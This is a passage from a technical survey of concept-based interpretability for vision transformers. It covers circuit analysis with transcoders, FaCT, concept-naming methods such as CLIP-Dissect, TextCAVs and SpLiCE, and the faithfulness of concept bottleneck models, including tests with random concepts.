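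The Waterbirds dataset is a harder test because most of its waterbirds appear on water and most of its landbirds on land. A linear classifier on CLIP correctly classified only 48 per cent of waterbirds on land. Chen and colleagues found one circuit for images with water backgrounds and another for land backgrounds, then removed the concepts that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy rose to 71 per cent for waterbirds on land and fell from 98 to 95 per cent for landbirds on land. With an ordinary SAE, the same procedure reached 53 per cent for waterbirds on land. Removing randomly chosen active concepts reduced accuracy for that group to 22 per cent.

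Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders mainly describe the MLPs. This is a serious gap in a ViT because only attention moves information between patches. A strong connection from "fur" to "dog" in the weights doesn't explain how fur in one patch affects the CLS token.

### Comparing differently trained ViTs

CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINO learned from images alone, and the supervised ViT learned from class labels. To compare the three models, Chen and colleagues added up the connections between each pair of layers. CLIP's connections were densest among the deep layers and DINO's between the shallow and middle layers, while the supervised ViT mostly connected neighbouring layers. In the supervised ViT, a concept for "cat" was already present in layer 8.

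They link these patterns to what each model does well, suggesting, for example, that DINO's emphasis on colours and textures explains its strength in tasks that need a prediction for every pixel. The explanation is plausible but untested, and with one model for each kind of training, the differences could also come from the training images.

The residual replacement study found that, in all three of its models, two images of the same class shared few circuit concepts in early layers and more in later ones, while images of different classes shared few in any layer. The type of training may therefore affect how a model arrives at a class, even if the overlap within a class grows with depth in all three.

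### FaCT: building the dictionary into the network

All the methods so far approximate the original network from the outside. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces), instead change the network so that the concepts' contributions to a class score add up exactly. They start with B-cos networks, an existing design that replaces the usual layers. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

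$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat{w}, x)\rvert^{B-1}$$

For a given input, the cosine is a number, and multiplying it into the weights makes the unit act as a linear function of $x$. A stack of such layers is a product of matrices, so the whole network reduces to a single linear map for each image.

FaCT inserts a top-k SAE without offsets at a chosen layer and passes only the reconstruction to the next layer. The class score is then a sum with one term per concept. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3 per cent of the score. The same calculation traces each concept back to the pixels, so FaCT does not have to assume that a patch token describes its own patch.

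These sums are exact, but they don't show how the output would change if a concept were absent. With $B = 2$, $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The effective weights are (0.6, 0), so the second input contributes nothing. Setting the second input to zero, however, raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. An input with zero contribution can therefore affect the output by changing the weights on the other inputs.

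Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this by deleting concepts in order of their contributions. The class score fell faster than when concepts were ordered by gradients or Sobol indices, so contributions are a good guide to importance even though they differ from the effect of deletion. At one layer, deleting only a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy. Those concepts contribute to every decision, which makes them important but not very informative about any particular class.

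FaCT lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points for every architecture tested, including a small ViT. This drop is relative to the same B-cos network without an SAE, so it excludes any accuracy lost by replacing a standard ViT with a B-cos one. FaCT also explains only the modified network, not a standard ViT already in use.

Sharing one dictionary between classes helps in examining mistakes because it shows which evidence the classes have in common, which separate dictionaries would not. When a FaCT model labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores. One other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball".

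#### Measuring consistency

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also introduce a score for whether a concept responds to similar things in different images, the C²-score. For each image $I$, they take DINOv2's features at the pixels that contributed to concept $k$ and average them into a vector $E_k(I)$. They then compare these vectors across pairs of images:

$$\mathrm{Consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} S_{k,I}\,S_{k,J}\,\cos\left(E_k(I), E_k(J)\right)$$

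where $S_{k,I}$ is the concept's share of its total activation that falls on image $I$. The C²-score is the average over all concepts minus the consistency of a random concept. The subtraction matters when comparing shared dictionaries with those built for one class. A random concept scores almost zero across all of ImageNet but about 0.40 within a single class, because images of the same class already look alike.

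On a ResNet-50, the score was 0.37 for FaCT and 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network. FaCT also scored higher than the individual channels on the ViT. In a user study of a convolutional model, people tended to rate concepts with higher scores more highly. The score depends on how similar DINOv2's features are, however. If the features for the grass around a rabbit also contain information about the rabbit, as the "Elsewhere" concepts suggest, a concept that responds only to grass could look inconsistent because different animals are standing on it.

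### What the dictionary may miss or impose

An SAE that explains 88 per cent of the variance leaves 12 per cent unexplained, and variance is a poor measure of importance, since a small part of a token could determine which of two similar species the model predicts. The residual replacement model keeps the unexplained part in its graph as an "error node". One of these nodes appears in the circuit for a concept that detects the left side of objects, so part of that circuit has no interpretation.

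FaCT's network never receives the residual and still loses less than 3 points of accuracy, so most of what the residual contains is unnecessary for classification, at least in B-cos networks. Individual predictions may still change, because new errors can be offset by corrections elsewhere, leaving overall accuracy similar.

Sparsity can also distort the concepts. Representing a green, round apple with "green" and "round" takes two active concepts, while "Granny Smith" takes one. Training therefore favours single concepts for combinations that occur often, even if the ViT represents the parts separately. In a larger dictionary, a concept such as "beak" may instead split into several concepts for different birds. The Granny Smith concept in the residual replacement study could be a step in the ViT's computation or a product of the SAE's sparsity training, and its high importance in the circuit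 doesn't show which.

The choice of training method may influence the conclusions even more. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that most directions in the DINOv2 dictionary are nearly perpendicular to one another, but some form small, tight clusters, and the dictionary concentrates on relatively few of the available dimensions. The researchers take the clusters and the concentration as evidence about DINOv2 and as a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis. But in *Archetypal SAE*, switching from a top-k SAE to an RA-SAE on the same family of models reduced the stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions the dictionary effectively uses, from 141.6 to 5.9. The DINOv2 study used an RA-SAE, so part of the concentration probably comes from the method.

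Other evidence against the hypothesis doesn't depend on the SAE. Since an attention layer adds up the weighted averages from its heads, Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of mixtures, such as one of kinds of animal and another of colours. In this view, a concept is a region around a typical example, and moving far enough in its direction leads away from anything the model would produce. About ten typical points per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE did. The comparison favours the typical points because they only have to fit one image, while the SAE's dictionary has to serve all images.

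If the proposal is right, a better SAE won't solve the problem. Fel and colleagues show that different sets of mixtures can produce exactly the same collection of tokens, so the activations of one layer can't determine which set the model uses. Identifying the set would also require the attention weights and each head's output, which none of these SAEs use as input.

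## How a discovered concept gets a name

NMF and SAEs return a direction and the images in which it is strongest, but not a name. Fel and colleagues chose the name "blade" for one of CRAFT's chain-saw concepts, and another person might have chosen "metal" or "long and thin". Until someone names the direction correctly, the user knows that the model found something in the image but not what it was.

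There are four main ways to connect directions with words:

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Models it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | the top images for a direction | a free description | any |
| CLIP-Dissect | activations on unlabelled images, and a word list | the best word and a match score | any |
| TextCAVs | a phrase, plus images and texts to train a map | a direction for the phrase, and its effect on a class score | any in principle, tested on a ResNet-50 |
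| SpLiCE | an image's CLIP embedding, and a word list | a few weighted words for the image | only CLIP and similar models |

Labelling by hand is slow, and people disagree. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) had two evaluators judge whether machine-made labels fitted the ten images that most strongly activated each of 500 neurons. (A neuron here is a single number in the activation, such as one of the 768 in a ViT's token, or one channel of a convolutional network.) The evaluators answered yes, maybe or no, and gave the same answer for 68.4 per cent of the neurons. One said yes and the other said no for only 2.4 per cent.

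An early automatic method, Network Dissection, compares the regions where a neuron is active with outlines of named objects and textures, and chooses the name whose outlines overlap best with those regions. People still have to draw the outlines, and the method can't find a concept that is missing from the dataset. The other three routes in the table avoid the need for outlines by using CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors (embeddings) in a shared space, where a photograph and its caption should be close together.

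### CLIP-Dissect: matching activations to words

CLIP-Dissect names a neuron in three steps:

1. CLIP compares every image in a large unlabelled collection with every word on a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each image, the method records the neuron's activation, averaged over all locations.
3. The neuron gets the word that best matches the images with the highest activations.

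The score for a word $t$ in the third step is

$$\sum_x \log\left(1 + p(x \in B)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\right) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

$p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word $t$ for image $x$ when choosing from the list, and $B$ is the set of images that show the neuron's concept. Since nobody knows exactly which images belong to $B$, Oikarinen and Weng set $p(x \in B)$ to 0.998 for the strongest image, falling to 0.97 for the hundredth, and to zero for all others. If the word doesn't fit an image at all, the score drops by 6.2 if that image is the strongest and by 3.5 if it is the hundredth. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$, penalises words that also fit the top images of many other neurons in the layer.

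The output neurons of a classifier are a useful test because their correct names are the class names. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the word list, CLIP-Dissect named 95 per cent of a ResNet-50's output neurons correctly, compared with 16 per cent for plain cosine similarity. Hidden neurons are harder, and two evaluators gave their labels an average score of 0.655, with yes counted as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0. For a ViT-B/16, Oikarinen and Weng show only examples. Near the output, the neurons with the clearest labels responded to places such as kitchens and highways, although the model had learned to classify objects.

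The method needs only one number per image, so it can also name an SAE concept by averaging the concept's strength over the patches. Averaging discards the concept's location in the image.

### TextCAVs: turning a phrase into a direction

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, start with the phrase and look for its direction in the model. This removes the need to collect example images for each CAV. They train a linear map $h$ from CLIP's space to the classifier's activation space, and another, $g$, in the opposite direction. If $e(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of an image and $a(x)$ the classifier's activation for it, training minimises

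$$\lVert h(e(x)) - a(x) \rVert^2 + \lVert g(a(x)) - e(x) \rVert^2$$

A text has no activation in an image classifier, so this part of the loss can't include texts. Nicolson and colleagues therefore add a cycle loss, which converts an embedding to the other space and back and penalises any change. For a text embedding $e(t)$, the penalty is $\lVert g(h(e(t))) - e(t) \rVert$. This helps preserve information during the conversion, but it doesn't guarantee that "striped" maps to the direction the classifier uses for stripes.

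After training, $h(e(t))$ is the CAV for any phrase $t$. As in TCAV, its dot product with the gradient of a class score measures the model's sensitivity to the phrase. Nicolson and colleagues use the layer just before the classification head. The gradient there is the same for every image, which makes the layer unsuitable for ordinary TCAV, but TextCAVs rank phrases by the size of the dot product and so need no images at this stage. One could also name a discovered direction after the phrase with the closest vector, but the *TextCAVs* experiments don't include this.

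For the class "bullfrog" in a ResNet-50, the top phrases included "american bullfrog", "green frog" and "musk turtle". These phrases are sensible, but they name the class or similar animals and don't show whether the model recognises a bullfrog by its colour or its shape.

A test on chest X-rays is more convincing. Nicolson and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the normal data and another on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a tube, pacemaker or other device. For each model, they ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by their effect on the score for a collapsed lung. The normal model's top 50 sentences included 13 that mentioned devices, and the biased model's included 44.

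Some of the highest-ranked sentences had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the model may use unexpected features, the map may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy. The last explanation seems unlikely at this layer, because the gradient is the class's weight vector.

### SpLiCE: an image as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a dictionary whose entries have names from the start. It contains CLIP's embeddings of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. For an image embedding $z$, SpLiCE solves

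$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $C$ are the word vectors and $w$ holds their weights. The penalty leaves about 5 to 20 words per image. Weights can't be negative because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. Nobody could say what "minus tiger" looks like.

The sum wouldn't work with the raw embeddings, because CLIP embeds images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from $z$ and the average word embedding from the columns of $C$, then rescale all the vectors to length 1.

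SpLiCE describes an image with a list of weighted words, and averaging the weights over many images of a class describes the whole class. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers" had a high weight, and nearly half of the class's validation images contained purple flowers. SpLiCE can reveal this kind of accident in the data because its words don't come from a language model's description of a butterfly.

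On an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, the sums of words classified images almost as well as the original embeddings did when compared with class-name embeddings. But their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was poor, often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic, such as camera orientation. They may be right, but the classification test can't confirm it. The test compares images with text, so losing a visual property that CLIP represents but captions don't mention would hardly affect the result.

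### Naming the neurons of whole ViTs

CLIP-Dissect is fast enough to survey entire models, labeling five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) applied it to all 12 layers of four ViTs with 768 neurons per layer. One model was trained on class labels, and the others were DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers used 113,305 probing images and kept only neurons whose match score was above their layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 per layer.

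Fewer than 100 different names appeared in an early layer, and roughly twice as many in a late one. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. A ResNet-50 followed much the same order. A ViT's architecture doesn't require it to start with colours, because its attention covers the whole image from the first layer, whereas convolutional networks have to build up from small regions.

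The names varied somewhat with the type of training. In late layers, about a quarter of CLIP's labelled neurons had names for activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. In the middle layers, almost half of MAE's labelled neurons had names for textures and materials.

Vision Transformers probably do progress from detecting colours in early layers to detecting objects in later ones. CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives an object's name to a neuron that detects a simple pattern, which would make early layers look more advanced than they are, yet colours still came first. The residual replacement study, which used SAE concepts and labels written by people, also found colours and lines in early layers and objects in late ones.

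The number of concepts is less certain. Neurons for different shades or arrangements of green all get the name "green", which appeared 19 times in the first layer of the supervised ViT. English has far more common words for objects than for colours, so counting names underestimates the variety in early layers. The selection rule also keeps a similar number of neurons in every layer, so we can't tell from the study whether some layers are easier to name than others.

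Dorszewski and colleagues then fine-tuned the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP on two new tasks, classifying 200 bird species and classifying eight types of blood cell. The late layers generally had fewer different names afterwards. For blood cells, names for colours and textures became more common, while names for objects and activities became rarer. For birds, names for colours became more common, but names for living things increased only slightly on average, mostly because of CLIP. DINOv2 changed least and was the most accurate on birds, at 87 per cent compared with 80 for CLIP, which suggests that it already had most of the concepts it needed.

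The probing images came from collections of everyday photographs, apparently for the fine-tuned models too. If so, the concept names for the blood-cell models describe how their neurons respond to photographs that contain no blood cells.

### Do discovered directions match human concepts?

A method that names directions will return a word for each one, even if it doesn't correspond to a human concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAE dictionaries with directions trained to predict concepts that people chose in advance. These reference directions come from a concept bottleneck model. There are 168 for birds, based on human annotations, and 3,545 for ImageNet, based on annotations by a vision-language model.

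The comparison uses the fact that concept strengths are never negative. All the sums a dictionary $D$ can produce therefore form a cone:

$$\mathcal{C}_D = \left\{ \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \; : \; \alpha_i \ge 0 \right\}$$

If the dictionary contains (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), its cone includes (1, 0), which is the sum of half of each. A human concept at (1, 0) would be inside the cone, although neither dictionary entry points in exactly that direction.

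Rocchi and colleagues therefore need several measures. Coverage is the share of the human concepts' squared length that non-negative sums of SAE directions can reproduce, with a penalty for large strengths. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the human concept scores that a linear function of the SAE strengths can predict. To compute alignment, they find the human concepts that best match each SAE concept, both in direction and in the images that activate them, and average these correlations over the SAE concepts. The table gives results for top-k SAEs on the CLS token, with randomly initialised, untrained SAEs for comparison.

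| Model and images | SAE | Coverage | $R^2$ | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, birds | trained | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16, birds | random | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | random | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2, birds | trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2, birds | random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
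| DINOv2, ImageNet | random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Coverage is a poor measure of whether an SAE has found human concepts. It is higher for the random SAEs because random directions spread out into a wide cone. In two dimensions, for example, three arrows at equal angles can reach every point on the plane. Coverage also depends heavily on how many concepts the SAE may use at once. On ImageNet with the ViT-B/16 and a larger dictionary, it rose from 0.01 with 0.12 per cent of the concepts active to 0.96 with 10 per cent active, while $R^2$ stayed close to 0.8.

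The ImageNet results for $R^2$ and alignment are better evidence. The SAE strengths predict about three quarters of the variation in the human concept scores, far more than with a random SAE, so they contain most of the information in those scores. But an alignment of about 0.35 means that a single SAE concept rarely matches a single human concept. A human concept such as "beak" may correspond to a mixture of SAE concepts.

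On birds, the trained SAE for the ViT-B/16 is no better aligned than the random one, and its $R^2$ is only slightly higher. With 8,192 concepts on a ResNet-50, $R^2$ for birds is almost 1 at every sparsity level, which suggests that a regression with so many inputs can fit nearly anything on a small dataset.

The SAE concepts may still be meaningful despite their low alignment. The average includes every SAE concept, and some may represent real visual properties that are missing from the human list. Rocchi and colleagues therefore treat the human concepts as a partial reference. The result also means that naming directions from a fixed list of expected concepts will leave many without a good match.

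### How names go wrong

#### The name fits only the strongest images

CLIP-Dissect's score uses the top 100 images, which is about 0.1 per cent of a collection the size of the one in the layer-by-layer study. When Oikarinen and Weng checked lower-ranked images, they found that the names usually fitted the top 0.1 per cent, but many images in the top 1 and 5 per cent were only loosely related to the name. Colour names still fitted lower-ranked images more often than object names did. A concept map on a new photograph will often show these weaker activations, where the name may not apply.

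Asking people to rate the top images doesn't solve this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) demonstrates the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron is active only for the pets (the dogs and the cat). Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the name. Precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

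| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the correct name for a concept is "pet". Rating only the top images amounts to measuring recall, which scores "animal" as high as "pet". Precision scores "dog" as high as "pet", and only IoU scores "pet" above both alternatives.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the measures. One randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels to imitate a name that is too specific, and the other adds labels to imitate one that is too general. The score should fall in both cases. Of 18 measures, only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. The kind of score CLIP-Dissect uses to choose words did not pass, so a high match score shouldn't count as confirmation that the name is correct.

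A practical way to check a name is to apply one of the five measures to images from the whole range of activations, including images where the neuron is inactive. These images should be different from the ones that produced the name. If people do the rating, some of the names should be random words as a control. In a crowdsourced study of CLIP-Dissect, random words still scored 2.61 out of 5 for how well they matched the top images, while the real labels scored 3.57.

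#### The name comes from the language model

CLIP-Dissect labeled one early-layer ResNet neuron "zebra" when the neuron probably detected stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detected blue. Human annotators made the second mistake too. The images that activate a neuron most don't reveal whether it detects blue or underwater scenes if nearly all the blue ones show the sea.

CLIP's associations can supply a name for something the images don't contain. Using only CIFAR-100, an image collection without birds, CLIP-Dissect found the correct species for 22 of the 59 output neurons that detect birds. It named the neurons for little blue heron and great white heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. These names happened to be correct, but if the neurons had been hidden ones, nobody could have confirmed the names by looking at the images.

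Lists written by language models introduce another bias, because they are unlikely to include accidental features of the training photographs, such as the purple flowers. For ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues asked a language model for the parts and surroundings of each class, so the candidates were things one would expect to find there. LAD also takes its phrases from a language model.

One way to check a name is to separate properties that usually occur together. The "zebra" neuron can be tested on images of striped fabric and of zebras with their stripes edited out. If it responds to the fabric but not to the edited zebras, the right name is "stripes". Nauta and colleagues used the same kind of test when they altered the hue of bird images.

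Another check is to keep the list of phrases fixed and change the model. The chest X-ray experiment is a good example, because names based only on general associations with collapsed lungs would have been the same for both models. An untrained network would be an easier control. If its neurons are named with equal confidence, the names are weak evidence of what a trained model has learned.

#### The concept has no short name

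Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons in their two ResNets have no simple description. Some may respond to different things at different levels of activation. A word list can also lack the right name for a concept. SpLiCE's list, for example, leaves out "red-breasted merganser" because the phrase is too long, and the method's ImageNet accuracy improved considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the list.

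The "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2, which are active around an animal but not on it, would be particularly hard to name. The images that activate the rabbit version most strongly would all contain rabbits, and CLIP-Dissect ignores location, so it would probably call the concept "rabbit".

Longer descriptions can help in some cases. Oikarinen and Weng tried combining pairs of words, with promising but inconsistent results. A naming method must also be able to leave a concept unnamed. Oikarinen and Weng suggest a minimum match score of 0.16, chosen so that the labels above it averaged at least 0.75 in their evaluators' ratings. This cutoff doesn't automatically carry over to other models, since match scores depend on the word list and the probing images. If no word reaches the cutoff, showing the user examples of strong, weak and absent activation is better than printing the best-scoring word.

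## Concept bottlenecks on transformer backbones

A concept from NMF or an SAE gets its name after the model has finished training, and the name can be wrong. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) starts with a list of names, such as "yellow belly" and "black cap", and predicts the class only from its scores for them. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

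Here $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ holds one score per concept (usually between 0 and 1), and $\hat{y}$ holds the class scores. In a ViT, $g$ is the backbone (the pretrained network without its classifier) plus a layer that turns the tokens into concept scores. The classifier $f$ is often a single linear layer.

Training requires images with both class labels and concept labels. The usual benchmark is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotated attributes such as wing colour. One can train the concept predictor $g$ and the classifier $f$ together, train $f$ on the scores from an already trained $g$, or train $f$ independently on the correct concept labels.

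If $f$ is linear, its weights give the exact contribution of each concept score to each class. In this sense the explanation is true by construction, as Kumar and Ahuja hold. But this applies only to the step from concept scores to classes. The network $g$, which produces the scores, is as opaque as any other, and nothing guarantees that its score for "yellow belly" measures yellow bellies.

### Correcting a concept score

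A CBM lets a user correct the model during use. Suppose a simple CBM has to tell goldfinches from chickadees, and a photograph of a goldfinch in poor light gets these scores:

| Concept | Score | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for chickadee |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 0.2 | 4 | −3 |
| black cap | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| white cheeks | 0.3 | −2 | 3 |

The goldfinch score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.1 and the chickadee score is −0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the model predicts a chickadee. A user who can see that the belly is yellow changes the first concept score to 1. This correction, called an intervention, raises the goldfinch score to 4.3 and lowers the chickadee score to −1.2, so the model now predicts a goldfinch.

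Interventions also test whether $f$ uses the concepts roughly as the annotators intended. It does if accuracy rises as the experimenter sets more concepts to their correct values. Researchers call this property intervenability.

### Concept Transformer and ASCENT-ViT

An ordinary CBM gives one score per concept for the whole image. The Concept Transformer, which Rigotti and colleagues introduced in 2021, also gives each concept a location. It represents each concept by a learned vector, or concept token, and compares it with the patch tokens through attention:

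$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(zP_q)(CP_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i V P_v$$

The table $z$ holds the $N$ patch tokens, and $C$ holds the concepts. The matrices $P_q$, $P_k$ and $P_v$ are learned, and $V$ holds the concepts' value vectors. The attention table $A$ has one row per patch and one column per concept. Its entries are the only part of the formula that depends on the image, so each class score is a sum with one term per concept. If "striped wing" has an average attention weight of 0.3 over all patches, and its value vector would add 5 to a species' score at a weight of 1, the concept contributes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A second attention table handles global concepts, such as body size, that have no location.

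The attention weights inside a ViT's backbone pass through many further layers before they affect the prediction. Here they lead straight to the class scores. Where annotators have marked the concepts in the image, training can also push the weights towards those marks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert A_{\mathrm{spatial}} - H \rVert_F$$

where $H$ holds the annotators' marks.

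*ASCENT-ViT* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025) adds information about scale, because a single patch size can't suit both the tip of a beak and a whole wing. A small convolutional network runs beside the ViT and produces features on grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 positions. For each patch token, the model learns to choose a few points on every grid and adds the features from those points to the token's 1,024 numbers. It then applies the Concept Transformer's attention step.

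Sinha and colleagues tested both designs on several datasets. AWA2 contains images of 50 kinds of animal, and KITS contains kidney scans in which the concepts are kidney, tumour and cyst. In the table, "found" is the percentage of a concept's annotated pixels that the attention map marks. For KITS, it is instead the percentage of all pixels that the map classifies correctly.

| Model | Backbone | CUB accuracy | CUB found | AWA2 accuracy | AWA2 found | KITS pixels |
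|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | ViT-Large | 81.0 | – | 53.1 | – | – |
| Concept Transformer | ViT-Base | 84.4 | 82.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 91.9 |
| Concept Transformer | ViT-Large | 86.3 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 94.3 |
| Concept Transformer | Swin | 85.7 | 82.3 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 92.8 |
| ASCENT-ViT | ViT-Base | 85.7 | 83.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 92.3 |
| ASCENT-ViT | ViT-Large | 87.3 | 87.2 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 95.8 |
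| ASCENT-ViT | Swin | 85.7 | 83.4 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 93.0 |

Adding concepts did not reduce accuracy. In a single run on CUB, a ViT-Base without concepts reached 82.9 per cent, compared with 84.4 for the Concept Transformer and 85.7 for ASCENT-ViT. The extra scales mostly improve the maps, and the gain is large only on ViT-Large. On AWA2 with ViT-Base, the gain is 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

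In the example maps, ASCENT-ViT marks the brown edges of a bird's wings, the tip of a beak and the middle of a cyst, all of which the Concept Transformer misses. On one scan with a small cyst, pixel accuracy rises from 88.4 to 91.2 per cent. ASCENT-ViT's maps also follow the concepts when Sinha and colleagues rotate or crop the image.

These maps are more specific than a heatmap because each belongs to a named concept, but their agreement with the annotations is weaker evidence than it seems. The "found" percentage ignores pixels that a map marks wrongly, so a map that covered the whole photograph would score 100. Training also pushes the attention towards the annotators' outlines where it can, so a good match mainly shows that the training worked. Since a patch token may not describe its own patch, a more direct test would cover the beak and check whether the attention to "beak" falls.

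### Adding a concept layer to a frozen backbone

Few datasets come with concept labels, and retraining a large ViT takes a lot of compute. Post-hoc CBMs avoid both problems by keeping the backbone fixed and training only two small layers on top. The first maps activations to concept scores, and the second maps those scores to classes. Post-hoc CBMs differ in where their concept labels come from.

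The original post-hoc CBM, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains a CAV for each concept on a separate labelled dataset such as Broden, which contains textures, colours and object parts. The CAVs form the concept layer. If the backbone is CLIP, the embedding of the concept's name can replace the CAV.

Oikarinen, Weng and others developed the label-free CBM, which labels the task's own training images. GPT-3 lists phrases that describe each class. CLIP then computes the similarity between every image and every phrase, and the concept layer learns to predict these similarities from the backbone's activations. The backbone can be any network, because CLIP only supplies the labels. A later version, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around objects described in a text prompt. A concept counts as present if the detector finds a box for it with enough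 confidence.

These methods often come close to the accuracy of the original backbone, which researchers have treated as a sign of success. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), a linear classifier on DINOv2 activations was 92.7 per cent accurate on 100 ImageNet classes. Adding a concept layer before the classifier lowered accuracy to between 89.3 and 92.2 per cent, depending on which vision-language model provided the concept scores.

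### Meaningless concepts classify almost as well

High accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts mean anything. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept list with random strings such as "yeoxs" and, in another test, with terms from Roman law. A CBM on a ResNet-50 still correctly classified more than 85 per cent of images from the 100 ImageNet classes.

The reason is simple algebra. If $W_c$ is the concept layer, $W_f$ the classifier and $a$ the backbone's activation, the class scores are

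$$W_f W_c\, a = W a$$

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used random directions as concepts and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts until it approached that of the backbone without a bottleneck. Real concepts gave only slightly higher accuracy than the same number of random ones. The backbone was CLIP's ResNet-50, and the pattern was similar with a ResNet-18 on CUB.

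Random concepts can work because the classifier can recover the original activation from the concept scores, whatever the concepts are named. Suppose an activation is (2, 3) and the concept directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The concept scores are then 5 and −1. Half their sum is 2 and half their difference is 3, which gives the original activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if all activations lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are almost certain to be enough for this recovery. For example, if a ViT's 768-dimensional CLS tokens all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 random concepts would almost certainly preserve all their information.

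Both studies ran these tests on convolutional backbones. The argument concerns only the layers after the backbone, so it should hold for ViTs too, but the number of random concepts a particular ViT needs would have to be measured.

Tapli and colleagues propose a concept layer with a ReLU in the middle, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. They also train the classifier to imitate a linear classifier on the backbone, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. Replacing real concepts with random words lowered accuracy on the ImageNet subset by about 25 points, from 85.5 per cent to about 60, where guessing would give 1 per cent. The concept list now makes a difference, but a large amount of information about the class evidently still gets through meaningless concepts.

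They also suggest checking a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. The maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61. On the ImageNet subset, relevant concepts averaged 3.66 and random strings 4.57. On CUB, the difference was much smaller, with 4.31 for human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for concepts about Roman law.

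### Right class, wrong concepts

Testing whether the concept scores are correct requires images whose true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a version of Elements, Nicolson and colleagues' synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Each image in this version shows one object from one of 36 classes, such as "red striped square". They call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the concepts in the image. This is narrower than faithfulness to the model's computation, but a CBM's explanation is of little use if its concept scores are wrong.

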